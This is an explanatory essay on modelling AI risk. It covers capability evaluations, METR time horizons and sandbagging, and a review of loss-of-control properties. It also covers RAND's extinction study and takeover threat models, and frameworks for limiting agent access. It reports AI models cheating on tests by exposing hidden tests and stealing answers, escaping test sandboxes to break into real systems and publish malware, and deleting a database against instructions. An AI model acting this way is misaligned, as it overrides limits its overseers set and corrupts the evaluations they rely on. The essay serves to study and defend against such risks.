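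A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill unless the testers have worked to elicit that skill. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a skill, and a model without the skill never passes the test. If a model with the skill would pass 60% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the skill from 50% to about 29%. If better elicitation raises that pass rate to 95%, the same failure lowers the probability to about 5%. A pass is stronger evidence than a failure, as long as the model did not cheat or remember the answers from training.

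Better prompts and tools may not help if the model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a capability test). CFG, a European think tank, reports that the UK AI Security Institute said it would not designate any AI system as "safe" and that evaluations alone were not sufficient.

Whether AI gives an attacker an advantage over hired experts also depends on how much the attacker can spend. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model. People had already been competing at this task, and METR estimated that human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. METR estimated that AI was cheaper than human work only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending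 on the model.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model would succeed half the time. Length here means how long a human expert needs, and the model itself is often several times faster. METR fits a curve to each model's results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve has roughly the form

P(success) = σ(a(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

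This is the exam formula again, with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. If h is 16 hours and the slope a is 0.6, the model succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks, 80% of the time on tasks of about 3 hours, and 10% of the time on tasks of about 200 hours.

A 10% success rate is too low for most businesses, but it may be enough for an intruder who can try again. If attempts were independent, ten of them would produce at least one success about 65% of the time, but real attempts are not independent. On tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

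In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite were that long, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In January 2026, METR had expanded the suite from 170 tasks, but in its February progress report it described the larger suite as nearly saturated.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks a model can't do in order to put an upper limit on its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its estimated time horizon of 12 hours came with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The choice of statistical model also adds uncertainty. In an analysis METR published in March 2026, most of the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, though they often raised the 80% horizons.

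METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

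GPT-6 Astra does far worse when it has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon under that condition between 8 minutes and 1 hour. The two estimates use different tasks, so their ratio means little, but a tester who had only the lower figure would badly underestimate what Astra can do.

Critics also question what the tasks represent. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a computer can score all of them, that none involves other agents, and that few punish mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark is almost useless for judging whether AI will soon replace workers or endanger people. METR accepts much of this description and has found that models do worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on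 real research work than METR's trend predicts.

Witkin's conclusion seems too strong for a risk model, because some harmful tasks resemble the test. An intruder looking for a software flaw knows at once whether an exploit works. Other harmful tasks, such as staying hidden from defenders for a month, are very different. In its June 2026 progress report, METR found that agents inside AI companies could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries. The November tests gave a similar result. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

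Tests of public models can also understate how capable existing AI models are. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that during an 11-week study at Anthropic, METR saw test scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. Anyone modelling the risk of accidents inside AI companies would need those scores.

### When a capability score depends on a propensity

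In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such runs.

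| How METR scored cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 by the standard method. If the cheating counts as success, the figure is more than twenty times higher. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks for which it most needed data.

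The best way to score these runs depends on the harm being assessed. A run in which Sol stole the answer is no evidence that it could carry out a long research project, so it is reasonable to count the run as a failure when assessing that ability, though Sol might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. But the theft does demonstrate a skill relevant to whether an agent could get around a hospital's access checks.

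The score therefore reflects both Sol's ability and its tendency to cheat. METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect how often models cheat, so new instructions could change the measured horizon even if ability stayed the same. A modeller who treats the capability score and the propensity to cheat as independent inputs will be estimating both from some of the same runs.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other scores from OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far beyond existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

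### What the experiments show about loss of control

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that appear in published accounts of how a power-seeking AI system could escape human control. They call their list "capability-focused", but it includes several tendencies, such as self-preservation and reward hacking (exploiting a badly specified reward). Most of the studies tested whether a model would show a particular behavior in a staged situation, where ability and tendency are hard to separate.

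Three raters scored each study on three kinds of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". Construct validity is whether the test measures the property itself or something else, such as memorised answers. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property. External validity is whether the result would hold in real use. A single "insufficient" made the evidence speculative. With no "insufficient" and at least two scores of "reasonable", a study counted as strong evidence for or against the property. Other results counted as weak evidence for or against it. A property's overall rating depended on all its studies. A strong study could lead to a rating of highly plausible or highly implausible, but only if no other study gave even weak evidence in the opposite direction.

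Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments in all. The review also worked out how its judgements would change with stricter or more generous raters.

| Property | Assessments | Judgement | Stricter raters | More generous raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
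| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

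External validity was the most consistent weakness. Of the 25 assessments, 24 were rated "proceed with caution" and one "insufficient". For example, one self-preservation study put 16 models into staged crises in which a harmful act was the only way to preserve their goal. A model that chose the harmful act might have been trying to survive or solving the puzzle it was given. In research on self-replication, one study found that models could copy themselves in a few complete scenarios, while another tested many separate subtasks and found that models fell short.

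Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This phrase describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Most of the ratings are weak because the tests were artificial, not because models passed demanding safety tests. Good evidence about the most dangerous properties may be impossible to collect responsibly, since the most realistic test of whether a model can spread across the internet would be to let it try. A severe danger could therefore keep a weak rating indefinitely.

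The ratings also describe models from mid-2025 or earlier. The review rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its situation, as weakly implausible. But in June 2026, METR observed substantial situational awareness in a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

None of this shows that the risk is high. Uuk and colleagues favoured influential studies, so their review probably includes too many striking positive results, and even these produced only weak ratings. They did not try to combine the eight properties into an estimate, because nobody has a validated model of how they interact. They also left out systems that are unpredictable but do not seek power, so the review contains little about accidents like the one at PocketOS.

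### Does more capability always mean more harm?

A threshold on a test score makes sense only if the danger rises with the score. For accidents, the danger may rise and then fall. Suppose the hospital agent wipes the records by mistake only if it gets access to the live database and then wrongly judges a reset to be safe. A weak agent might get access 5% of the time and then misjudge the reset 60% of the time, so it would cause an accident in 3% of cases. A middling agent might get access 70% of the time and misjudge the reset 30% of the time, which raises the risk to 21%. A very good agent might nearly always get access but misjudge the reset only 1% of the time, so its risk would be about 1%. The agent at PocketOS seems to have been in the middle. It was good enough to find and use the token, but it did not check what the deletion would destroy.

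If a very capable agent wanted to wipe a hospital's records, or an extortionist told it to, its better judgement would no longer protect the hospital, and its skill at getting access would let it do more harm. The same improvement in capability can therefore lower the risk from accidents and raise the risk from misalignment or misuse. A risk model with a single capability score and a single threshold would not capture both effects.

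People also give better agents more work. If a hospital group gives an agent 100 jobs a year and it makes a serious mistake in 2% of them, it causes two accidents a year. A better agent with an error rate of 0.2% causes ten if the group trusts it with 5,000 jobs a year. Whether greater capability reduces accidents therefore depends partly on how fast people hand over tasks.

Capabilities can also help defenders, since a model that finds software flaws is useful both to an intruder and to an engineer trying to fix them first. METR found that agents are better at discovering vulnerabilities than at stealth, which may favour defenders for now because both sides need to find flaws but only the intruder needs to hide. That advantage helps little if a hospital takes three months to install a fix and an intruder with a similar model can find the same flaw in a week.

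## Physical feasibility

A modeller who includes physical feasibility asks whether an agent with a harmful objective and enough skill could get everything else it needs to cause the harm. Looking for a flaw in a hospital's software takes little more than a computer and some time, but larger harms usually also require materials, energy, machinery and other people's work. If the agent could not get what a pathway requires, that pathway fails however clever the agent is.

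### Three kinds of limit

People who call a harm physically impossible may mean that it faces a natural limit, an industrial limit or a time limit. A natural limit is something the laws of nature forbid. An agent cannot send a command to an unplugged backup disk, however intelligent it is, although it might persuade someone to plug the disk in. An industrial limit is something that existing industry cannot yet do. No law of nature prevents robots from building and running a data centre without human help, but nobody has robots that can do it. A time limit applies when the agent could cause the harm, but so slowly that someone would stop it first.

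Suppose 20 hospitals keep their records on separate servers, and an AI maintenance agent takes 15 minutes to wipe each server. If staff notice after 40 minutes and cut off its access 20 minutes later, it will have wiped four servers. If the hospitals share one database, the agent can wipe all the records with a single command before staff can respond.

Natural limits apply to every future system, but industrial limits last only until industry changes, so the modeller needs to forecast them as well as measure them. Time limits depend on how quickly people notice and act. A hospital group, for example, can respond faster by hiring more night staff.

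*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opposing opinions about AI risk, includes a sceptic's argument that a runaway AI would need vast planetary resources and that Earth does not have enough energy or materials. The limit on energy is industrial rather than natural. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries thousands of times more energy than people use, but the AI would lack the equipment to capture it and the undisturbed years to build that equipment. It is also unclear why an AI would need so much energy to do people irreversible harm.

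### RAND's study of extinction

The best-known attempt to examine physical feasibility separately is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, a US research organisation. The team examined only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. Vermeer writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, in Scientific American, that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and then tried to disprove it.

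They set a demanding standard for extinction. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, and a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The team examined three threats:

- **Nuclear weapons.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. Even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 existing warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.
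- **Pathogens.** They could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach those too.
- **Geoengineering.** They concluded that the mass production of very potent greenhouse gases could make Earth uninhabitable. In a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they call this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". But they were unsure what AI would contribute to it.

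Sources disagree about whether nuclear war could cause human extinction. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health says nuclear conflict has "extinction potential" this century, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. An editorial that *The Lancet* published with the analysis calls the likelihood low. The commission emphasises famine, which would spread to regions far from the fighting as food systems failed. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as extinction, since a famine could kill most of the world's population and still leave the few thousand survivors that Vermeer has in mind. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* that human extinction would take events that are either historically very rare or entirely new, which makes any conclusion deeply uncertain.

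From the three scenarios, the RAND team derived four things an AI would need:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems, meaning machinery that computers control, such as chemical plants;
3. a way to keep running once nobody is left to maintain it;
4. enough skill at persuasion and deception to get people's help and stay hidden.

They concluded that an AI's attempt would fail if it lacked any one of these four. Vermeer says that extinction would be immensely challenging to bring about and could not happen by accident in any of the three scenarios. But he also thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

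Only the second and third requirements are mainly about the physical world. The others are an objective and a capability, so even a study meant to examine only feasibility had to consider the other factors. Few of the obstacles the team found are natural limits. Vermeer's argument about nuclear weapons depends partly on the current number of warheads. The obstacles to the other two threats include the ways people could respond, by isolating themselves from a disease or noticing that the gases were being produced. The same method might therefore lead to different conclusions in 2050.

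The third requirement is probably the strongest protection at present. According to the RAND paper, if enough people died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". *Why They Disagree* presents a similar argument that if superintelligence arrives before machines can sustain themselves, an AI that caused civilisation to collapse would die out, and some people would survive. However, an AI that could plan ahead would have a reason to wait until it no longer needed people. A separate RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Those robots would still need spare parts, which people or other machines would have to make.

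The RAND report also accepts that a capable adversary might combine several methods, in which case no single method would have to reach everyone. Studying each threat separately therefore makes extinction look harder than it might be.

### What changes if the AI takes control first

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory replied that RAND had studied the wrong route to extinction. It argues that people who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, but show enough strength to make the rest give up. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed 1,150 people by the group's figures. Once an AI had control, the group argues, it could cause extinction by any means and over any timespan, if that was its goal.

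The reply identifies a real gap in RAND's argument, because the difficulty of killing everyone directly is little evidence of how hard it would be to gain power over them. But the Dutch example is less helpful than it looks, because the invaders had an army in the country to enforce their orders, and the Dutch could expect most people to survive a surrender. An AI would need a substitute for the army. The Observatory suggests that it could use stolen money to hire people, or use the media to manipulate what people believe. Both are possible, though hired helpers would be no use in the last stage of an extinction, when they would be among the victims.

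The time limit would still apply in full while an AI was taking control, because people could notice and respond. Once its control was secure, it would have no deadline. If it still relied on people for electricity and repairs, it would have to replace them to become independent, but it would have years to do so.

The four requirements change greatly if the outcome is loss of control itself, which need not involve any deaths. The system would not need to aim for extinction, because a tendency to evade oversight could be enough, whatever it was trying to achieve.

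The AI would then have much less need to integrate with physical systems. It would have no use for chemical plants, but it would need computers, electricity and some way to stop people from switching them off. It might have copies in many places, or people might depend on it so heavily that they would not dare to switch it off.

An AI system does not need to be able to run without human maintainers as long as people keep maintaining the machines. They might do so because they were deceived or paid, or because a shutdown would do them too much harm. For the loss to be permanent, they or their successors would have to continue indefinitely, or robots would have to take over the maintenance.

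Persuasion and concealment still matter, and on many pathways they matter more than before, because the AI would now depend on people's cooperation for longer. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) similarly lists abilities that AI would have to improve greatly before such a disaster was possible: planning over long periods on its own, concealing what it does, escaping supervision, getting into real-world systems and withstanding attempts to switch it off. The list does not include access to energy or materials. Deception is not strictly necessary, though, because in the gradual disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, people hand over their decisions openly.

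Loss of control requires still less under a looser definition. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also published by RAND, defines it as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The loss can be temporary, so a badly supervised agent that shut down a power grid for a week could meet this definition with only one of RAND's four abilities, access to the grid. RAND's conclusion about extinction is therefore poor evidence that loss of control is unlikely.

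### Routes that nobody can describe

The Observatory also complains that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. Something far more intelligent than people might find a method no person has thought of. People who believe in such methods have trouble explaining them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over what he saw as irresponsible AI development, wrote in September 2026 that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, dismisses the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi". One reader of the Observatory's post asked why it did not begin with a counterexample, a strategy an AI could use.

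Failing to find a route to human extinction is evidence that none exists, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find one. Three researchers who studied three familiar threats could easily have missed a fourth. They also found one scenario that they thought might refute their hypothesis and another that they could not rule out. Citing the study as proof that AI cannot kill everyone goes beyond what they claimed.

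People who worry about unknown routes often point out that a beginner can be confident of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict a single move. This is a good answer to anyone who demands an exact plan. But the beginner's confidence comes from thousands of earlier games, and it depends on the position, since a grandmaster with only a king left cannot win. So the analogy supports unknown routes only if the physical world gives a superintelligence enough options, which is the point in dispute.

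A single convincing example would refute the claim that no route exists, but no finite search could refute the claim that some route does. The Observatory more or less concedes this when it says that "number crunching would do little to either prove or disprove such a scenario". A claim that is hard to test may still be true, but if a modeller answers every obstacle by saying that a superintelligence would find a way round it, no fact about the world can change the estimate, and the model no longer takes physical feasibility into account.

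There are two ways for a risk model to account for routes to catastrophe that nobody has thought of. One is to study what nearly any route would need: working computers, electricity, and either human helpers or capable robots. Researchers can measure how long data centres run without staff, how many general-purpose robots exist and how quickly companies notice rogue agents. The other is to give unknown routes their own probability and publish it. For example, a modeller might put the chance of some catastrophe at 1%, with 0.1 percentage points coming from routes that someone has described. Readers can then see that nine tenths of the estimate is a judgement about unknown routes, and that a perfect defence against every described route would only lower it to 0.9%.

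### From knowledge to physical work

AI models outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which has led many people to worry that novices could use them to make dangerous pathogens. These tests don't measure whether a novice could carry out the laboratory work, which takes more than knowing what to do.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited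 attempts but no one to teach them. The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks.

| Completion of the core sequence | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, a difference too small to be meaningful. The low totals are more informative. Both groups did much worse than the researchers and forecasters expected, and access to AI did not get most novices past the practical difficulties. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the weeks, those with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that it would have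 helped them.

AI seemed to help somewhat with individual tasks and steps. On cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the results, the researchers estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, or from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. A modeller can't get the effect on the whole core sequence by multiplying that figure across the three core tasks. Doing so would give about 2.9, whereas the researchers estimated 1.32.

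*Why They Disagree* includes the claim that AI gives no meaningful help with biological weapons beyond ordinary sources of information. The trial is consistent with this claim but does not establish it. So few participants finished that the researchers calculate they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. They also provided the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. A novice working alone would have to find and pay for everything first, so the completion rates probably overstate what that person could do. The trial also does not show how much AI helps trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

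The study is even weaker evidence about later models. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got access to GPT-5 only in August 2025, about two weeks before the study ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for newer systems. Some failures came from the models' mistakes, such as recommending the wrong materials, and better models may make fewer of them. Others came from participants' lack of manual skill, which better advice may not fix. Equipment that automates laboratory work could remove part of that obstacle, and the risk would then depend heavily on who is allowed to use the equipment and who checks what they make with it.

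## Deployment context

Deployment questions include who may use laboratory equipment and who checks what they make with it. Similar questions arise for the hospital agent. The hospital group cannot change what the underlying language model learned in training, but it decides what job the agent does, what the agent can access and who reviews its work.

The agent's use case is to install updates and clear faults. Its environment includes the staff on shift and every other system that reads from the same database. Its affordances include the database connection and may include a folder where someone once saved a password. It may have permission to read the records but not to delete them. Its safeguards may include an alarm, an engineer's review and a separate backup.

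A risk model should distinguish between two things that people call "permission". One is a rule that software enforces, as when a database rejects any delete command from the agent's account. The other is an instruction to the agent, such as an order to wait for an engineer. An enforced rule works whatever the agent tends to do, unless the agent finds a way around it, while an instruction works only if the agent tends to obey. A modeller who gives the agent a low propensity for disobedience and then lists the instruction as a safeguard counts the same good behaviour twice. At PocketOS, the company intended its token for a narrow use, but no software enforced that limit.

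### How the *Playbook* grades loss of control

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025), bases its approach on these external factors. It uses "deployment context" more narrowly, to mean only the use case and environment, and treats affordances and permissions separately.

Official definitions of loss of control differ, so Stix and colleagues looked at the scenarios researchers describe. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 relevant scenarios, 12 of which were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They wanted to rank these 12 by severity (how many people the event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun), and used economic cost as a stand-in for both.

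| Grade | What it covers | Estimated cost | Scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deviation | Limited harm that is easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | Between the other two | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | About $540 trillion | 4 |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted this figure for inflation. They do not count deviations as loss of control, partly because none of the 12 scenarios was that small. But people who write about the dangers of future AI have little reason to describe small mishaps, so the lack of such scenarios reflects what they choose to write about more than where the boundary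 should be.

The grading has other weaknesses. It uses a single dollar figure for both the severity and the persistence of each scenario, so it cannot distinguish a terrible event that ends quickly from a milder one that nobody can stop. Stix and colleagues leave such cases to future research and exclude gradual disempowerment as too uncertain. Money is also a poor measure of harm to patients. Stix and colleagues value a life at $50,000 in one of their pandemic scenarios, a figure taken from the legal scholar Richard Posner. At that value, an outage would have to kill 28,000 patients before the deaths alone put it over the boundary.

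The records outage would almost certainly be graded a deviation. Stix and colleagues give that grade to two real incidents. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's database against instructions. In the other, an OpenAI agent bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They add that some deviations may be early warnings of worse events. A hospital group can ignore the "deviation" label and still use the rest of the framework.

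### Which deployments are high-stakes

Stix and colleagues call a deployment high-stakes if a malfunction there would probably have severe effects and if complex systems and time pressure make it likely to spread before anyone can respond. They do not claim that malfunctions are more common in such settings. The use case matters as much as the environment. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army is in a military environment, but it isn't high-stakes in the way a system for choosing targets is.

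Their initial list contains critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. They would refuse some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits.

The hospital agent probably qualifies if every site reads from one database, but it may not if each hospital has its own server and the agent works on one at a time. The hospital group can therefore lower the stakes by changing its systems, without changing the agent.

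### Cutting access down to the job

The next step is to ask whether the job requires each affordance and permission, what else each would let the agent do, and how to narrow those that remain. This applies the security principle of least privilege. The *Playbook* gives the example of an agent that manages someone's email. The agent does not need internet access to answer messages, and it can archive old ones instead of deleting them. It might need the calendar, but it can work from a version that shows only when the user is busy.

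The hospital group could do the same for its maintenance agent:

| Proposed access | Does the job require it? | Possible limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connection to live records | Yes | One hospital at a time |
| Right to install updates | Yes | An engineer approves each one after a trial on a copy |
| Right to delete storage | No | The agent marks storage for deletion and an engineer deletes it |
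| Access to staff files | No | Remove it, since they may contain passwords |
| Access to backups | No | Remove it and let a separate program make the backups |

Each limit makes the agent less useful. A fault at three in the morning may now have to wait for an engineer, a delay the group might have bought the agent to avoid. Stix and colleagues accept that restrictions make AI systems less useful, and they expect commercial pressure to weaken those restrictions. They also tell deployers to consider whether the agent could persuade staff to give it more access. An engineer who gets 40 approval requests a night may stop reading them, and the agent could then gain access with little or no persuasion.

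### Why begin with external factors?

Stix and colleagues would ideally base a framework on capabilities and propensities too, but they think such a framework would not yet be of much use to policymakers. Researchers disagree about which capabilities loss of control requires. Even where they agree on one, such as autonomous replication, they disagree about its parts, including whether a system must be able to copy itself. They also don't know how much of a capability is dangerous. When the *Playbook* came out, one of Anthropic's thresholds for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while one of Google DeepMind's was based on how much a model had accelerated AI development. Researchers also have no agreed way to assess several capabilities in combination.

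An engineer can quickly revoke a password without settling any of these questions. That is a good reason to start with access, but it doesn't show that access contributes most to the risk. The framework also requires some knowledge of capability, because its checklist includes questions about what behaviour a permission would unlock, given what the system can do, and whether the system can manipulate its users. A hospital group that underestimated the agent would answer both questions wrongly and leave it with too much access.

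### Deriving restrictions from a system's errors

A deployer with hundreds of permissions to review has to start somewhere. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, suggest starting from the mistakes an AI system makes on test questions about its intended job. Pistillo also worked on the *Playbook*. The method has three stages:

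1. The deployer tests the system on questions that resemble its real work.
2. For each wrong answer that the system gives too often to be chance, the deployer lists the affordances and permissions the system would need to carry it out.
3. The deployer restricts those that the wrong answers need and the right answer does not.

The deployer restricts anything that at least one wrong answer requires and the right answer does not.

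In one example, an AI assistant at a US intelligence agency has 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing. Some lines are marked with a classification level and others are not. An analyst cleared only up to "secret" asks for a summary. The right response is to leave the unmarked lines out, propose a level for each and refer them to a human reviewer. It would be wrong to silently mark them all as top secret, silently mark them all as unclassified, or use them in the summary unmarked.

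Pistillo and colleagues list four affordances and ten permissions that the assistant would plausibly need to carry out the wrong answers. They restrict two of the permissions, one for editing the notes to add marks and one for writing summaries from unmarked lines. If the agency's software enforces both restrictions, the assistant can still do the right thing but can't carry out any of the wrong answers.

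The paper does not test any AI system, so it has no results on how often one would choose a wrong answer or whether the restrictions would reduce harm. The researchers also wrote the wrong answers themselves. The paper acknowledges the usual problems with benchmarks, including unrealistic questions, gaps in coverage and systems that recognise a test, and presents the method as a complement to fuller threat modelling.

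The method would work well for the Friday-night update. Resetting the database requires the password and permission to delete, while waiting for an engineer requires neither, so the group can remove both. The method would not help where the correct and incorrect actions need the same permission. Suppose an update has to convert every patient's medication list to a new format. Converting the lists correctly and scrambling them both require permission to rewrite them. Restricting access would block both, so the group needs a safeguard that checks the result.

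### Does anyone know the whole context?

These methods assume that assessors know what the agent can reach. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that models in six of Anthropic's runs had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems.

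In the tests, a model was asked to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew that the connection was open. Anyone assessing the risk at the time would have recorded "no internet access" and concluded that the model could not harm outsiders, however skilled it was. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

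A modeller can allow for such mistakes. Let q be the probability that the agent has wider access than the assessment says. Then

P(harm) = (1 − q) · P(harm | access as assessed) + q · P(harm | wider access).

Suppose the yearly chance of a long outage is 0.01% if the hospital agent has only the access on the list and 10% if it has more. If there is a 2% chance that the list is wrong, the overall chance of a long outage is about 0.21% a year, and roughly 95% of that comes from access nobody recorded. The group would gain more from testing what the agent can actually reach than from shortening the list further.

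The misconfiguration opened the access, but the models' propensities also seem to have affected what they did with it. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 came to recognise that its target was real and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, wrongly decided that it was in a simulation, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns that three cases are too few to compare the models.

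In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It has since published another assessment that adds a fourth incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four occurred in tests built by the same partner, and that outside partners must now meet certain requirements before running unreleased models without safeguards. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* says that the new assessment contradicts the July explanation. If so, a risk model that attributed these incidents to deployment context alone would be wrong.

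The same problem is larger for companies that sell general-purpose models, since customers connect the models to their own tools. If one customer in a thousand gives the model dangerous access, a developer with 10,000 customers has ten dangerous deployments and cannot tell which they are. The *Playbook* arguably does not require the developer to know every context, because each deployer can assess its own. However, a hospital group that knows its own network still lacks the developer's knowledge of the model's rare behaviours. The developer could publish what the model did in tests with wide access so that the group could plan for that behaviour. The developer can also build in safeguards that apply in every deployment. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models, which were switched off for the tests, would have blocked the behaviour in these incidents.

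### Contexts that change after the assessment

A correct assessment can go out of date, for example if someone moves the hospital's backups onto the same storage as the live records to save money, or if the supplier replaces the agent's model with a more capable one. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. A reassessment prompted by a change happens only if someone notices the change and thinks it matters.

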